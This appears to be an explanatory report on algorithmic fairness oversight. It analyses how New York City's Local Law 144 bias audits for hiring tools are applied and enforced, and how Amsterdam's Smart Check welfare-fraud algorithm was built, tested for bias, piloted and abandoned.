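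An auditor could guess applicants' sex and race from their names, but guesses introduce errors. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which proposes criteria for audits under this law, accepts such inferred data only as test data, the rule's term for anything other than records of the tool's real use. An employer may rely on test data only if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and must explain how it obtained the data.

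The rule also allows auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Alder can rely on a pooled audit if it contributes its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling gives small employers a large enough sample, but it can hide a disparity at any one of them. Suppose Alder's 400 applicants join 2,000 men and 2,000 women from other employers, where 45% of the men and 43% of the women were selected. The pooled data has 990 selected men and 915 selected women out of 2,200 each, so Alder can publish a ratio of 0.92 although its own is 0.61. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) of the auditing company Eticas, adds that the data may not come from New York.

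*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rule leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is a particular problem because the employer hires the auditor but often leases the tool from a vendor, which controls the model and its training data. Without access to the model or the data, an auditor can calculate selection rates but can't explain why they differ between groups.

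### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The State Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies that DCWP had already reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a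 consultancy that sells bias audits. Nobody has established that all 17 were actual violations, and one company could account for several.

DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of published audits that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so every company had published something. The sample can be used to find faults in published audits, but not to estimate how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

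DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. But when the Comptroller's staff posed as complainants and phoned the city's 311 helpline, most of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even if the helpline worked, applicants who never received a notice would probably make few complaints.

DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Its claim about violations is weak because it had hardly looked beyond the employers that published audits. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, closer reviews of bias audits and checks that employers renew them each year. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations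 without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had identified.

Wright and colleagues had attributed the reliance on complaints partly to the law, because they read it as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller found instead that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city can look for violations itself without amending the law.

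### New leadership in 2026

The city now seems more willing to enforce the law. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. By November, the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which urged companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

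The law's duties appear unchanged. In August 2026 the city's page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still linked to the 2021 law and listed no amendment. So although more staff could find more faulty audits, they would still have to work out how much weight each employer gives its tool.

Federal policy may be moving away from disparate-impact enforcement. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo in June argued that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. If federal agencies stop pursuing disparate-impact cases, employers will have less to fear from publishing a low ratio and less reason to improve it, because Local Law 144 relies on other laws to attach consequences to the figure.

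### Is a narrow duty a good start?

The law's defenders can point out that its audits are practical, because an auditor doesn't have to know who was qualified and anyone can check the arithmetic. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* also credits the law with requiring employers to disclose the source of the data and the number of people left out. The Cornell researchers and the Comptroller could criticise the audits only because some employers had published them, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 audit report is normally confidential.

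The law may also have changed what employers do. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers avoided AI hiring tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The researchers think the law's most likely benefit is that it makes employers discuss what their tools do and whether they need them. But using fewer tools doesn't necessarily reduce discrimination, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law doesn't require anyone to audit their decisions.

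This defence works well for the impact ratio, because selection rates are easy to measure. It doesn't work well for the rule on who must publish one, because that rule depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, which is hard to measure. Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer claims to use it. They also suggest a common repository for audits and a minimum impact ratio, even if the minimum is arbitrary.

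The first two proposals would keep the duty narrow and make it much easier to enforce. The minimum ratio is harder to justify, because even a perfect tool could fail it. The city could instead require any employer with a ratio below 0.8 to publish an explanation and have different recruiters reassess a sample of the rejected applications. Alder could then keep its tool if the new judgements supported the rejections, and would otherwise have to look for the cause.

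## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a careful process and a biased result

New York's law requires employers to have a finished tool measured for bias and to publish the result. Amsterdam started measuring earlier, while it was still developing Smart Check, an algorithm for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city followed nearly all the usual advice on responsible AI. It tried the system on real applicants in 2023, then abandoned it because it couldn't show that the system treated them fairly.

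Amsterdam took many of the steps that process standards require or recommend, but it wasn't seeking a certificate, so the case doesn't test any particular standard. Outsiders can check much of what happened. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, asked for Smart Check's code and documents, and the city disclosed them immediately. Lighthouse studied the system with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and published its methods and data. The main article is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which Guo and Geiger wrote for MIT Technology Review. The city's shorter account is Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024).

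### Why Amsterdam wanted an algorithm

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit her home, which can delay her payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

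Officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. In February 2020, a court in The Hague had also ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy.

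### The steps the city took

The city's entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, describes many of its precautions. Together with the journalists' account, it gives this list:

- **An explainable model.** The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information about an applicant. Staff can therefore see what raised her score.
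- **Excluded variables.** The model did not use gender, nationality or age. The city also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.
- **Bias tests.** The city compared errors across groups, both for the model and for its own caseworkers.
- **Impact assessments.** It assessed the effects on data protection and human rights, and used a framework from the Netherlands Court of Audit.
- **Outside review.** The consultancy Deloitte and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission approved the project, as did the city's own data protection officer.
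- **Human checks.** One employee had to confirm that a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. Staff also received training against automation bias.
- **Consultation.** The city presented its plans to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups.

### What the model learned from

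Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. It gave each application a risk score and flagged those that scored above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy".

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records could learn the investigators' past prejudices. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

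The second problem was that people under investigation aren't typical applicants. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A model trained on such data will tend to score ordinary applicants too high.

The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose exactly half the training cases were investigation-worthy, compared with 7% of real applicants, and the two populations were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to real odds of

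(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

or a probability of about 9%. Without a correction for this difference, investigators would find nothing in about ten out of 11 applications that scored just above the threshold.

### The Participation Council's objections

City staff first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections.

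The council argued that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory. The city accepted this, removed age and others that could introduce bias, and reduced the total number of variables.

It also considered the use of personal data disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Even a model that flagged all 30 fraudulent applications in 1,000 and a tenth of the other 970 would flag 97 honest applicants, about three for every fraudulent one. The real ratio could have been better, because the city was also looking for ordinary mistakes.

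In response, the city took extra care to show that it used the data responsibly, and it argues in its register entry that Smart Check improved proportionality by reducing unnecessary investigations. The city was comparing the algorithm with its caseworkers, whereas the council questioned whether the city should score every applicant at all.

The third objection was that the city used algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. The city published its register entry in spring 2023, which helped with transparency, but it did much less about democratic control. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

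Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved the project, saying there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, told the journalists that everyone had been against it. The council stopped taking part after six months.

### Choosing a fairness measure

In the CV-screening example, selection was good for the applicant. Here it is bad, so a false positive is someone whom the model flags although her application doesn't need investigating. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model:

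| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged applicants whom it flags wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share: share of all applicants whom it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: share of applicants not needing investigation whom it flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |

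Non-Dutch applicants do worse on three measures, but Dutch applicants do worse on the false discovery rate. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too much on the model's efficiency.

This was a thoughtful choice, and a practical one, because investigators can calculate the false positive share by re-examining only the flagged applications.

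But an equal false positive share can still leave people with nothing wrong in their applications unequally exposed. Lighthouse's figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones didn't need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, the city would have counted it as fair. The false positive rates would have been

13.7 / 53 ≈ 26% for Dutch applicants, and 13.7 / 40 ≈ 34% for non-Dutch applicants.

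A non-Dutch applicant with a correct application would still have been more likely than a Dutch applicant to be investigated needlessly. No fairness measure would have avoided every such conflict, because the groups differed in how many of their applications needed investigating.

### The first test

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

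The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It had no information about nationality or gender, so removing those variables hadn't been enough to prevent the bias.

The city's caseworkers had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. If the city had not tested their decisions too, it might have assumed they were neutral. Guo and Geiger note that organisations rarely test their existing process in this way before replacing it.

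### How reweighting changed the model

The team tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count for more and others for less. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), a paper on a software toolkit for reducing bias, describes a version that removes the difference between groups in the share of favourable labels. An example with invented figures shows how this works:

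| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

Before reweighting, 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western ones are investigation-worthy. Afterwards both figures are 50%, so the model is less likely to treat a feature common among non-Western applicants as a warning sign. Amsterdam's weights also raised the Western figure and lowered the non-Western one.

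The method doesn't identify which old labels were wrong. It would remove the difference whether past investigators had been prejudiced or one group really had made more mistakes, for example because the forms were in its second language.

Reweighting worked by the city's chosen measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. De Koning took the results as permission to continue.

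However, reweighting substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate, and the city did not try to correct the bias against men. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap too. Lighthouse Reports found this problem, and the city later confirmed that its bias analysis hadn't considered whether applicants had children.

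Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally for nearly two years, had warned that a model could become fairer to migrants as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran between spring and late summer 2023, though sources disagree on the exact months. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

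The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch applicants. Caseworkers had previously wrongly flagged the same groups more often.

According to the journalists, the model also failed at its main purpose. The number of investigations rose, and the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, which would be consistent with the unrepresentative training data. The city could easily have raised it. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse doesn't claim to know the cause.

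In the city's more favourable account, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. On performance, the journalists' version has better support, because they published figures the city had calculated for them, while the city's summary gives none. But the comparison with caseworkers was weak. Guo and Geiger describe a human reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse's methodology describes the model as fully replacing the old process. If Lighthouse is right, the city had no caseworkers' decisions from the same months to compare with the model's.

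The two accounts of bias may disagree less than they appear to. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and half were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. It would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men, but the gap between the two rates would be only about two percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about three. A journalist who reported that women fared worse and a statistician who called the result inconclusive would both be accurate.

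The city treated an inconclusive result as reason enough to stop. De Koning said that it could not "definitely" state that the model wasn't discriminating. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system, as the European draft on bias does.

### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown it was useful or necessary enough to justify that risk. De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to test and improve the model.

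Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced he was ending the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The city council agreed on 17 April 2024 not to extend the pilot or develop the model further. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What the process achieved

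Through this process, the city found bias in the first model before it could affect anyone, and found it again in the pilot. It recorded both results and acted on them, although it had already spent years on the project. It also learned that its caseworkers were biased, which it might never have discovered otherwise.

The city's openness allowed an outside audit. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data. The city returned totals for eight demographic splits at three stages of the project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement known to Lighthouse. Lighthouse had to trust the city, which could have supplied false numbers. It saw no sign that the city had done so, but the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

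The process didn't produce a model that was both fair and more useful than the caseworkers, and the model it approved failed within months. The reviewers' approval, the impact assessments and the successful reweighting all came before the pilot, and none of them predicted its results. The problem appeared only in live use, which is a good reason to require testing of real-world outcomes, something the European bias draft only recommends.

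The public Algorithm Register's entry on Smart Check is out of date. It lists the system as "out of use", but the version last changed in September 2025 still includes the city's findings from before the pilot that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff.

### Did the process work?

On one reading, the careful process ended as it should, because the city tried Smart Check on a limited scale, found that it didn't work and stopped. De Koning had welcomed the project as an experiment that the city would continue only if it succeeded. Half a million euros and a few months of live testing were a small loss compared with the childcare benefits scandal.

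The process didn't stop the project by itself, which weakens this reading. The people closest to the evidence wanted to continue, and they stopped only when a politician who feared justified criticism overruled them. By then, some applicants had gone through needless investigations.

De Zwart thinks the city used every tool in "the responsible-AI tool kit" on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". The tests could show whether the model flagged two groups equally often, but not whether a city should score everyone who asks for help, or whether it had picked the right problem. He suggested an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, raised the possibility of spending the money on staff who would contact people in person. She worried that the city's many protocols had obscured political questions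 that "you cannot put into a checkbox".

This reading is mostly right, but the Participation Council did ask in 2021 whether to build the system, and answered no in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. The city treated that answer as comments on the design, removed some variables and carried on. The process didn't require anyone with the power to refuse the system to respond to the objection. The elected council could have debated the objection in 2022 and set conditions for continuing, instead of hearing about the project a year later.

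Refusing to use Smart Check would have had a downside too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, points out that the city went back to a process its own tests had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than caseworkers. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the old process, she replied that her group had always said it was there. Her reply supports Berkers's concern about the caseworkers, but it doesn't justify using Smart Check, which was no better at finding problems and had a similar bias.

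### After Smart Check

The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after Groot Wassink announced the end of Smart Check. In its published decision, the city government explains that an evaluation had found the arrangement wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). It promised a replacement and planned to consult organisations representing benefit recipients in the meantime. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check.

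The caseworkers have also received some attention. A letter from Gemeente Amsterdam refers to a December 2023 motion in which the city council asked how the city prevents bias in handling welfare applications. The city also promised a report on human bias in the process, but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, said the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

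A later study of what benefit recipients think about AI in welfare decisions used Smart Check as an example. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly and didn't overcome their basic rejection of such systems. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in development, which Amsterdam did, but the people it involved asked the city to stop.

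Elsewhere in the Netherlands, the national framework for responsible algorithms is often unknown and too complex, and entries in the Algorithm Register are incomplete, according to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), a report for local governments.

Amnesty International wants governments to answer no to the Participation Council's question in all cases. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that in June the organisation called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and urged public bodies to stop using them immediately. Van Trigt adds that there is strikingly little evidence that such algorithms work.
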